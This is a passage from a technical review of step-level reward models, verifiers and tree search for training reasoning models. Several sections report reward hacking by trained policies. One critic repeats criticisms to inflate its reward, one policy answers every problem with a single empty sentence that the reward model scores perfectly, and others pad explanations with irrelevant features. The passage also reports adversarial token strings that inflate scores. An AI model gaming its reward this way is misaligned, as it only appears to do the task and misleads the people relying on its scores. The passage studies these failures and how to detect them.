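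*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts PRIME's idea to agents that act over several turns. It trains the reward model on pairs of attempts at the same task, so training requires only knowing which attempt was better. The paper describes PRIME as applicable only to tasks with binary outcomes, although Cui and colleagues used the fraction of tests passed as the outcome for code.

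*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the reward model is trained to fit only the total score for a complete solution, while the policy learns from the scores for its parts. Suppose a correct solution should total +1. The loss is the same whether the decisive step gets +1 and the others get 0, or an irrelevant step gets +3 and the decisive one gets −2. Comparing many solutions should rule out some of these bad divisions, because the irrelevant step will also appear in wrong answers, but the loss doesn't measure whether any individual step's score is correct.

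Comparisons by other groups are less favourable to PRIME than the original one by Cui and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues report that the PRIME model averaged 48.9% on five sets of mathematics problems, while their own run with answer checks alone averaged 48.3%. Rahman and colleagues list 43.6% for PRIME and 43.9% for answer checking. These runs used different training problems and preparation, so they cannot isolate the effect of the token rewards. The comparison by Cui and colleagues does isolate that effect, but only for one family of models.

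### A critic that repeated itself

Updating the reward model does not prevent all reward hacking. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained critics, language models that compare two replies to a request, describe their flaws and name the better one. A critic that guesses will be right half the time, so rewarding only the verdict also rewards poor critiques. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter critic.

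The group therefore added a process reward for critiques that matched those written by people. Another language model extracted the points in each critique and measured the overlap. Only 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had human critiques, so a learned model, updated throughout training, predicted the reward for the rest.

An early version measured *recall*, the share of the human's points that the critic also made. The critic then wrote a huge number of criticisms, which raised the reward but made its verdicts worse. The group switched to the F1 score, which also penalises points that the human did not make. This worked for longer, but late in training the critic began repeating the same criticism. Its replies became extremely long, and its process reward kept rising while its verdicts got worse. The group then instructed the model that measures the overlap to check for repeated arguments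 first. This instruction addresses one known exploit, like the repetition filter that failed in the PURE experiments, but the group reports no further trouble.

A second safeguard ties the process reward to the verdict. The critic gets nothing for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct one, and a bonus for a good critique only if the verdict is correct:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is correct} \end{cases}$$

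A critic therefore never gains by giving up a correct verdict for a better-looking critique. When the group removed this condition, performance stalled or declined later in training. The 7-billion-parameter critic trained with the condition averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, going by the individual scores, compared with 61.6% for the same critic trained without a process reward.

These experiments also included a critic with 32 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the largest policy in the mathematics experiments above. It averaged 73.0%, compared with 70.1% and 70.4% for two earlier critics of the same size. The earlier critics had different training data, and the group did not train a 32-billion-parameter version without the process reward for these benchmarks. The result therefore shows that the method runs at that size, but not how much the process reward contributed.

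Computing the process reward and updating the model that predicts it added 26% to the time per training step for the 7-billion-parameter critic and 17% for the 32-billion-parameter one, when scoring ran in parallel with writing new critiques. In smaller trials, updating the predictor beat freezing it by 0.6 points for one base model and 0.8 for another. Updating it twice as often per round, with a higher learning rate, was worse than freezing it.

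## Testing a step reward before relying on it

Each repair above stops particular exploits, so a team still has to find out how its PRM fails before using it in search or training. The test that takes the least compute is to check whether the PRM finds errors in existing solutions. The team can also edit those solutions to see which changes affect the score, and train a policy on the score to see which of the PRM's errors an optimiser can exploit.

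### Finding errors in fixed solutions

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used for several comparisons in earlier sections, contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems from grade-school to olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first error in each solution, if any, and had reference solutions to consult. A solution stayed in the set only if three of at most five annotators agreed. This rule removed about 30% of the solutions, probably including many of the hardest to judge.

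F1 is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracies on flawed and correct solutions, so it is low when the PRM does well on only one kind, and zero when the PRM accepts everything. On the MATH problems, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM located 18.0% of the errors and accepted 82.0% of the correct solutions. The ordinary average is 50, but F1 is 29.5.

Some PRMs output a number and need a threshold to turn it into a verdict. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 on the grade-school problems. Beam search and reinforcement learning use the number itself, but F1 doesn't measure whether the PRM ranks two acceptable steps correctly.

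*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) has a label for each of its 83,456 steps and sorts the errors by type. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K to introduce eight kinds of fault, such as redundant steps, circular arguments and missing conditions. A ninth category has only correct solutions that take different routes to the answer. Volunteers checked a tenth of the set and approved over 92% of the changes, so a few percent of the labels are probably wrong.

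The PRMBench score combines an F1 for faulty steps with an F1 for correct steps. F1 here has its usual meaning, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes the score as the arithmetic mean of the two F1s. An arithmetic mean penalizes PRMs only lightly for approving nearly everything. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps and caught only 21.2% of faulty ones, yet it scored 60.0, compared with 50 for random guessing and 83.8 for people.

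| Model | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM, 7B | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| GenPRM-7B | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| GPRM-14B | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| o1-mini, without PRM training | 87.9 | 68.8 |

The newest of these is GPRM (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which scores each step using its own earlier verdicts and the steps that follow. The later steps help it recognise a detour that proves useful, but in a search the policy has to complete every candidate before GPRM can score it. GPRM's training data also included PRM800K, the source of the PRMBench solutions, so its PRMBench score of 74.6 may overstate how well it does on new material.

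ProcessBench no longer separates the best models well. *OPV* (2025) found that most long-reasoning models scored above 90% when they only had to detect whether a solution contained an error. ProcessBench's solutions came from twelve models that did not reason at length, and the mistakes in them tend to be elementary.

Scores are lower on *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses open-ended problems in advanced mathematics. GPT-5 (2025) reached an F1 of 85.8 for judging steps and 69.7 for finding the first error, according to *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026). *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that the strongest PRMs reached only 35 to 60 for judging steps.

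Results in mathematics also carry over poorly to other subjects. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested PRMs and general language models on 3,595 solutions in science and logic. Both kinds of model found errors much less reliably than in mathematics. The PRMs tended to overlook errors, while the general models flagged too many.

Getting better at solving problems does not automatically make a model better at verifying solutions. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on its own validation problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5% with reinforcement learning. The model did worse on every external test of verification than it had before the training.

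### Why a good score is not enough

Song and colleagues tested whether PRMBench predicts how well a PRM chooses among finished solutions. They used seven PRMs to choose from eight solutions per problem, then compared the PRMs' ranking on this task with their ranking on PRMBench. Somers' D, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.05. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM came last on PRMBench and second at choosing solutions. All seven were between 72.7% and 75.1% accurate at choosing, so their order on that task may be largely chance, but a team could not have used PRMBench to pick the best one.

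Optimisation widens this gap. A benchmark measures the PRM's average accuracy on text that was not optimised against it, while training pushes a policy towards the text the PRM overrates most. If a PRM gives full marks to a solution that is just one empty sentence, testing it on 3,400 ordinary solutions will not reveal the flaw, because none of them consists of that sentence.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 73.5, among the best for PRMs of its size. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still ranked a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM first overall in a ProcessBench comparison. By then, another group had shown the effect of training a policy on the 7B model's scores.

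### Editing the wording and the logic

In *Reward Under Attack* (March 2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues tested PRMs under increasing pressure. They first had GPT-4o edit ProcessBench examples in eight ways. Four edits changed only the style, so the score should have stayed the same. The other four damaged the logic or the match between question and solution, so the score should have dropped sharply. To score a whole solution, they used the lowest step score from the Qwen PRM and the final step's score from the Skywork PRM, matching how each was trained.

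| Edit | Average change, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Average change, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the wording shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
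| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style edits moved most scores by less than 0.1. The logic edits had uneven effects. Adding an invented assumption, such as a sentence that declares two unknown numbers to be greater than 20, lowered a solution's score by 0.78 on average with Qwen but only 0.15 with Skywork. The drop with Qwen was also inconsistent, since many of these solutions lost their entire score while a substantial number lost almost none of it.

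The results for unrelated questions leave it unclear which PRM handles this edit better. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalised the mismatch, with a peak near −0.8, and that Qwen largely failed to detect it. The averages in their table suggest the opposite, and Skywork's average of −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25, is hard to reconcile with a main peak at −0.8. The averages may also understate how strongly the PRMs detected the mismatch, because a solution whose score started at 0.3 cannot lose more than 0.3.

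In a second test, a string of 100 optimised tokens raised the average score of flawed solutions to unseen problems from 0.31 to 0.92 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and with Qwen it fell.

### Training on the score alone

The third test trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems using ordinary reinforcement learning, with a PRM's score as the only reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Tiwari and colleagues recorded accuracy throughout but did not use it in training.

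With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the policy wrote elaborate mathematics that was wrong. Accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems.

With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so the PRM accepted it, much as Cheng and colleagues' PRM had accepted "Thank you."

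To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, the group went to AIME 2025, which the policy had not trained on, and had the trained policy's solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics. Better reasoning should keep its score under rephrasing, while a favoured style should lose it. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 for the rephrased solutions. The share of the gain that disappeared is

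$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} = 43\%$$

Rephrasing does not normally lower scores this much, judging by the larger Skywork PRM, whose scores on ordinary solutions fell by only 0.02 on average. The check therefore seems to detect a style that training had introduced. But the other 57% should not count as better reasoning, because the policy still solved almost nothing. That portion may reflect features that rephrasing doesn't change, such as the number of steps or the kind of formula.

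The set-up used by Tiwari and colleagues made failure likely because a 1.5-billion-parameter policy solves hardly any AIME problems. Training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce, and exploiting the PRM was the easiest way to a higher reward. In the PURE experiments, larger policies trained on easier problems with only a PRM's reward improved before the hacking began. Tiwari and colleagues also didn't run a comparison with an answer check. Their test proves that these exploits exist and that a policy finds them in ordinary training, but it doesn't show how soon a stronger policy would start using them.

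### Comparing a verifier with the exact reward

In mathematics, nobody can compute the true quality of a step, so a team can't measure exactly how wrong its PRM is. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true reward for a piece of reasoning.

A set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each request is described by ten features, such as the user's role and any earlier violations, which makes 124,416 possible requests. The policy receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A program checks all the possible requests to find every *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of features that is enough to determine the decision but would not be if any feature were removed.

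The true reward $r^*$ is an F1 score. Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and recall is the largest share of any single reason that the explanation covers. If three features settle the decision and the explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, precision is 3/8, recall is 1, and the reward is 0.55. Explanations also lose points for being too long or stating the wrong decision. The policy gets one reward per explanation, so the experiment concerns errors in a score for reasoning and doesn't test whether dense rewards help.

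The group then built seven faulty verifiers and measured each one before training. *Selection error* is the probability that a verifier $V$ scores the worse of two texts higher, with ties counting as half:

$$s = P\big(V(t) > V(t') \mid r^*(t) < r^*(t')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(V(t) = V(t') \mid r^*(t) < r^*(t')\big)$$

Selection error is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a coin flip. If the true labels are only right or wrong, it equals one minus the AUROC. The *gap* is the average of $V - r^*$. A verifier is *optimistic* if its gap is positive and *pessimistic* if its gap is negative.

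Next, the group trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on each verifier for 150 updates and scored the trained policies with the exact reward. Before training, the policy scored 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from runs with different random seeds.

| Verifier | What it gets wrong | Selection error | Gap | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
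| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features settle the decision, ignores irrelevant extras | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons and checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads whether the text cites a feature, 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
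| Noise, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Relies on a model to identify the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

### Four ways the training went

The policy hacked the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by citing more and more irrelevant features, which neither verifier penalises. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on 96 explanations for rule sets that the policy had not trained on, while their true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations became slightly shorter, so monitoring length alone would not have revealed the added features.

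Training mostly stopped with the outcome-only verifier because nearly every explanation stated the right decision. In 137 of the 150 updates, all eight explanations in a group got the same reward, so GRPO-style training had no reward differences to learn from. The policy drifted, and its true reward fell slightly.

Noise weakened the training signal without creating anything for the policy to exploit. At 5% it did little harm, but at 15% and 30% the policy ended up worse than it started. With an earlier version of the training code, which did not limit the size of each update, the policy's score collapsed to 0.083 at 15% noise. The amount of noise a run can tolerate therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the verifier.

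Outdated rules, coarse categories and the language-model judge did little or no harm. They often gave the wrong score but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and this kind of training relies mostly on the ranking within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues had expected the judge to be hacked, because at the start of training its average score was 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731. Its low selection error suggested that it would not be hacked, and it was not, though this was a single run.

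Damage, meaning the true reward lost relative to training on the exact reward, roughly followed

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $u$ is the share of updates in which the rewards within a group differed. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the measured damage was 0.20. The group fitted the formula to these same 13 runs, however, so the close match is not a prediction.

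### What held up in replication

The group rebuilt the experiment in different software and varied the model, the numerical precision and the amount of initial training. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten comparisons, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage than pessimistic ones with the same selection error. The outdated rules and coarse categories were again harmless.

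The size of the damage did not replicate. It was 0.218 in the original sufficiency runs but 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. For the first replication, the original formula predicted 0.311, but the result was 0.084. The group ruled out three technical explanations and could not account for the difference. A team can therefore use selection error to compare verifiers, but not to predict how much accuracy a run will lose.

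A small pilot may miss reward hacking, because a weak policy may fail to find an exploit that a better one will use. In one replication, the sufficiency verifier cost Phi-3.5-mini only 0.017, but the loss rose to 0.087 when the same model was given more initial training.

The group also tested the trained policies on five unseen, real access policies. The hacked policy still cited nearly every feature, with a recall of 0.965, and its precision of 0.702 was practically the lowest of the six variants. Yet its F1 of 0.779 was the highest, because citing everything happens to raise F1 on those access policies. Anyone who looked only at F1 would have picked the hacked policy as the best.

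The task is narrow, with ten categorical features and policies of at most 4 billion parameters. The audit also revealed the sufficiency verifier's weakness before training because its test texts included deliberately padded explanations, which another team's test set may lack. A sample of ordinary explanations would have contained less padding and produced a lower selection error.

### A procedure for a team

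The same audit works for a PRM if people label the steps. Measuring selection error requires pairs of candidate steps from the same prefix, one better than the other. With 400 independent pairs, a measured error of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.02. The pairs should cover early and late steps separately, since PRM scores predict the outcome less well early on. For a PRM that outputs the probability that a step is correct, the gap is its average score minus the share of steps that are correct. If the scores average 0.85 and 70% of the steps are correct, the gap is +0.15.

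The limits in the table are judgement calls. In the original experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, every verifier with a selection error below 0.1 reduced true reward by at most 0.065, while optimistic verifiers with an error of about 0.2 led to reward hacking.

| When | What to measure | On which data | Do not start, or stop the run, if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Share of errors found and share of correct solutions accepted, reported separately | A few hundred labelled solutions from the policy that will be trained | The PRM misses most of the errors |
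| Before training | Selection error and gap | Labelled pairs from the same policy | The error is above 0.1 with a positive gap, or near 0.5 with any gap |
| Before training | Scores of deliberately bad replies | Empty openings, repeated or filler steps, solutions to a different question | Any of them outscores an honest solution |
| Every update | Steps per solution, tokens per step, repeated text, replies without an answer | The solutions sampled for training | Any of these changes abruptly while the reward rises |
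| Every update | Share of groups in which all solutions get the same reward | The same solutions | It passes one half |
| Every checkpoint | PRM reward and accuracy | Several hundred problems whose answers the reward never uses | The reward rises while accuracy falls by more than two standard errors |
| Every checkpoint | Loss of score after rephrasing | About 100 high-scoring solutions, compared with solutions from before training | The loss is several times what it was before training |

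The accuracy check works only with enough test problems. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 500 problems and 9.1 points with 30, so a test on the 30 problems of one AIME year would detect only a very large drop in accuracy. On hard problems, a correct answer is also weak evidence of sound reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 51.8% of the correctly answered solutions to olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems, compared with 3.5% for grade-school problems. People should therefore also read a sample of the solutions with correct answers.

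A pilot run should use the policy that the team intends to train, because of the Phi result. It should also last as long as the planned run if the budget allows, since hacking in the PURE runs began only after hundreds of updates. In one run, the hacking then spread within about five updates, too fast for accuracy tests every 25 updates to catch. The team should therefore run the text measurements, which take little compute, at every update.

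A team that uses the reward only to guide search can skip the training checks. It should compare the search's accuracy at several budgets with that of a majority vote using the same number of tokens, and stay below the budget at which the search's accuracy starts to fall. If a training run crosses one of the limits, the team running it can return to the last checkpoint before the change, add the new exploit to its collection of bad replies, and repeat the earlier tests on the repaired reward.

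## Choosing between step rewards, tree search and simpler methods

The best-known decision against both step rewards and tree search came from DeepSeek in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes the training of the company's R1 reasoning model, lists PRMs and MCTS as unsuccessful attempts. It adds that these failures don't rule out producing a good reasoning model with either method. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the attempts, so later experiments are the best test of DeepSeek's reasons.

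### DeepSeek's reasons against PRMs

DeepSeek gives three reasons. Fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Whether a step is correct is also hard to determine, because labels from models may not be good enough and human labelling does not scale. Finally, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the training process. DeepSeek accepts that PRMs can rank finished answers well and help guide a search, but in its large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the added computation.

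Defining a step has turned out to be less of an obstacle in mathematics. PRIME, whose policy had 7 billion parameters, scores every token, so it needs no step boundaries. DeepSearch, described below, cuts the text every 256 tokens and used a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. But in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, none of several ways to split and score solutions gave a useful training signal.

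Labelling has improved as well. ThinkPRM, for example, needed only about 8,000 step labels. But even the strongest PRMs did poorly on Hard2Verify's open-ended problems. Outside mathematics, the PRO-Step judge's ratings of which reasoning steps were useful hardly matched those of a stronger model. DeepSeek's objection therefore still applies to subjects without an answer key, which is where a good step reward would be most valuable.

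Reward hacking seems close to inevitable when a PRM is used alone. Every PURE run that relied only on a PRM ended in hacking, while adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented it for the whole reported run. Retraining the PRM is also practical at this scale, since updating it in every round made PRIME's training steps 28% longer.

These policies had at most 7 billion parameters. R1 has 671 billion, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. A stronger policy may find exploits that a weaker one misses, so success at 7 billion parameters does not rule out DeepSeek's objection at R1's size.

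DeepSeek did use learned rewards for requests such as creative writing, where no rule can check the reply. It trained one reward model to judge helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of replies, and another to judge safety. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

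### DeepSeek's reasons against tree search

DeepSeek tried to reproduce AlphaZero's training loop. It had the model mark its reasoning steps with tags and ran MCTS, guided by a pre-trained value model, to find answers to training questions. It then trained both the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the cycle.

DeepSeek had two problems with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). First, text can continue in exponentially more ways than a chess game, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node. The search could then get stuck on a solution that was better than its close alternatives but not the best available. Second, the value model guides every step, so its errors directly affect the quality of the text, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one accurate enough for the training loop to keep improving the model. DeepSeek did find that MCTS with a pre-trained value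 model can improve answers at inference.

Later search methods handle the large number of continuations better. Width-limited search, for example, beat ordinary MCTS while using far fewer tokens for policies of 8 to 14 billion parameters. The value model is still a problem when the reasoning is written in ordinary prose. The two systems below in which tree search helped training both use an outside check. DeepSearch has no value model, and AlphaProof trains its value model on proof attempts that a program has checked.

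### Training on the final answer

DeepSeek's alternative was to reward the final answer. It first trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with a rule that checked the answer and the format of the reply. In each update, the policy wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. If $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, the training algorithm, GRPO, gives that solution the credit

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

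Every token in the solution receives the same credit. Suppose one of 16 solutions is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the credit is +3.87 for the correct solution and −0.26 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the policy learns nothing from the question. This happens in 85% of groups when the policy solves a question 1% of the time.

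Verifiable rewards remove the labelling and the scorer, but they require a great deal of sampling. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, during which the policy wrote 5.3 million solutions. Each could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, the policy generated about 27 billion tokens, compared with about 4.8 billion for the *Math-Shepherd* labels.

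Rewards based only on the final answer require answers that can be checked, and they can reward correct answers reached by luck. R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

Smaller policies gained less from this kind of training. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 updates. A Qwen model of the same size reached 72.6% after *distillation*, here fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1. A team with a small policy may therefore gain more from a stronger model's solutions than from any reward design. Distillation requires a stronger model, however, and DeepSeek expects that surpassing the best existing models will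 still take larger-scale reinforcement learning.

### One long solution that corrects itself

As training progressed, R1-Zero wrote longer solutions and began to check its work, reconsider earlier steps and try other approaches. This resembles a tree search written out as one text. In Tom's shopping problem, the policy might apply the discount to the shoes, write "wait, the coupon covers the shirts too", and redo the discount. The policy needs no separate scorer to do this, so there is no PRM to exploit or retrain.

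The main drawback is waiting time, because the model has to generate the tokens one after another. A single 24,000-token solution takes 24 times as many sequential steps as the best-of-24 search in the earlier example, although both generate the same number of tokens. A tree search can also drop abandoned attempts, whereas in a single solution they stay in the text, where they take up memory and may influence later steps.

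In a long solution, a wrong assumption near the start can affect everything that follows. Nothing else checks the policy's work, so the solution fails if the policy doesn't correct its own mistake. Even so, models distilled from R1 did better on mathematics than CRISP did with the same base models.

### Votes and final checks

Parallel sampling adds other attempts, and a majority vote needs no scorer either. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the following accuracies on AIME 2024.

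| Model | One answer | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.6% | 83.3% |

With a vote over 64 answers, the 7B model beats a single answer from the 32B model by 10.7 percentage points, or about three of the 30 problems. If the two models' solutions are equally long, the 64 answers take about 14 times as much compute as the single answer. GPT-4o gains little from voting because its most common answer is seldom correct. Voting also cannot correct a mistake that the policy makes most of the time, and it works only if a program can tell whether two answers match.

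If a program can check answers when the system is in use, one correct attempt is enough. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 64 independent attempts. A vote over the same attempts fails whenever some wrong answer appears more often than the right one. Sampling with a check fails mainly when the policy almost never produces a correct solution, which is when tree search can help most.

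### Tree search inside training

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used MCTS to find training solutions for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy had already had 3,000 updates of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and more of the same training was bringing little improvement. *DeepSearch* ran the search only on problems that the policy had failed in all of four attempts, and stored each solution it found so that it did not have to search for it again.

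Each node of the tree is a segment of 256 tokens, and each expansion generates eight candidates for the next segment. The tree is at most 64 segments deep, which allows solutions of up to 16,384 tokens. The group also tried segments of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Longer segments gave the tree fewer branches and made it less likely to contain a correct solution. Shorter segments required the software to reprocess the preceding text more often, and this reprocessing already took up most of the computing time.

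A program compares each finished solution with the answer key and gives it +1 or −1. If none is correct, the search selects the one that the policy wrote with the most confidence. Average accuracy was 62.95% with this method and 62.09% with random selection, possibly because confident mistakes reveal habits that training can correct.

The result then goes back along the path. Segment $i$ of a solution with $l$ segments receives

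$$\max\left(\frac{i}{l},\; 0.1\right) \times (\pm 1)$$

so in a correct 20-segment solution, segment 5 gets 0.25 and segment 15 gets 0.75. A segment that has been part of a correct solution never loses credit for later failures, and its first success erases any earlier penalties. The sign of the score therefore shows whether the search has found the prefix to be viable, while its size depends partly on position. This division of credit is crude, since the decisive idea in a solution may come in segment 5.

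Unusually, the search also compares all the unexpanded nodes in the tree and continues from the one with the highest priority, rather than working down from the root. A node's priority depends mainly on how well its parent has done, with a small bonus for depth.

In a test on 1,200 very hard problems, the selected solutions had an average reward of −0.82 with the ordinary rule and −0.65 with the new one. Each reward is +1 or −1, so about 9% of the solutions were correct with the ordinary rule and 18% with the new one. A tree took about 20 minutes with the ordinary rule and 18 with the new one, so the new rule helped mainly by finding more correct solutions rather than by saving time.

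| Training after the first 3,000 updates | GPU hours | Average accuracy, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70% |
| Ordinary, 325 updates | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary, 1,875 updates | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch, 50 updates | 330 | 62.95% |

At nearly equal compute, tree search raised the score by 1.2 percentage points. The group's headline claim of 5.7 times fewer GPU hours compares DeepSearch with the longest ordinary run. The group also reports a 72-fold efficiency improvement over the starting model's training, which took 24,000 GPU hours, but DeepSearch needs those hours too because it starts from that model.

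Whether the search helped depended on its details. Plain MCTS reached 60.27%, below the starting model, although the paper's text describes this as a limited improvement. Under a different rule for passing results back up the tree, accuracy was 61.38% with one score per solution and 61.85% with a score for each segment, so scoring segments added about half a point. Choosing from the whole tree added another 0.6 points.

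DeepSearch partly answers DeepSeek's objection to tree search in training by leaving out the value model, the part DeepSeek found hardest. It does this for a small policy whose ordinary training has stalled.

### Proofs that a program can check

The case for tree search is strongest in formal proof. Users of Lean, a proof assistant, build a proof by applying commands called *tactics*, each of which changes the list of things still to be proved. Lean rejects invalid tactics immediately, and a small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof.

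*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero. A 3-billion-parameter network takes the current proof state as input, suggests tactics and estimates how much work remains. A tree search uses these estimates to select where to continue.

Every tactic receives a reward of −1, so the reward is dense, but it follows a fixed rule rather than a learned score. Unnecessary tactics lower the total, and the attempt ends only when the proof is complete or time runs out. If a tactic splits the proof into several parts, the value is the lowest value among the parts. For example, if two parts need 3 and 8 more tactics, the value is −8 rather than the sum, −11, although the search must still prove both parts.

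If the network overrates a state, the search wastes time there and may miss a proof elsewhere, but it cannot return a false proof because the kernel would reject it. A PRM-guided search in ordinary prose has no such protection, so an overrated solution may become the final answer. However, the kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the intended question, and an incorrect translation can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

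To get enough practice problems, AlphaProof's developers used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Wrong translations did little harm in training because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. The main reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) running for 20 days. As training progressed, the search needed far fewer simulations to solve the same share of problems.

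More search on each new problem also helped. Increasing the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one TPU, a 360-fold increase, raised the share of problems solved by more than 10 percentage points on two sets of competition problems. AlphaProof could also generate variants of a hard problem and train on them before retrying the original, which raised the share by another 15 points. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry after several days of computation.

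*NanoProof* (2026) compares the compute used by several provers. For AlphaProof, it adds 100,000 TPU-days for the translations and lists 500 TPU-days per problem for training on variants, a thousand times as much as the 12-hour search. HyperTree Proof Search, an earlier MCTS-based system, took 1,260 days of Nvidia A100 time to train, and a system called ABEL took 96. The chips differ in speed, so the comparison is rough, but formal tree search clearly does not always need as much compute as AlphaProof used.

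### Newer provers

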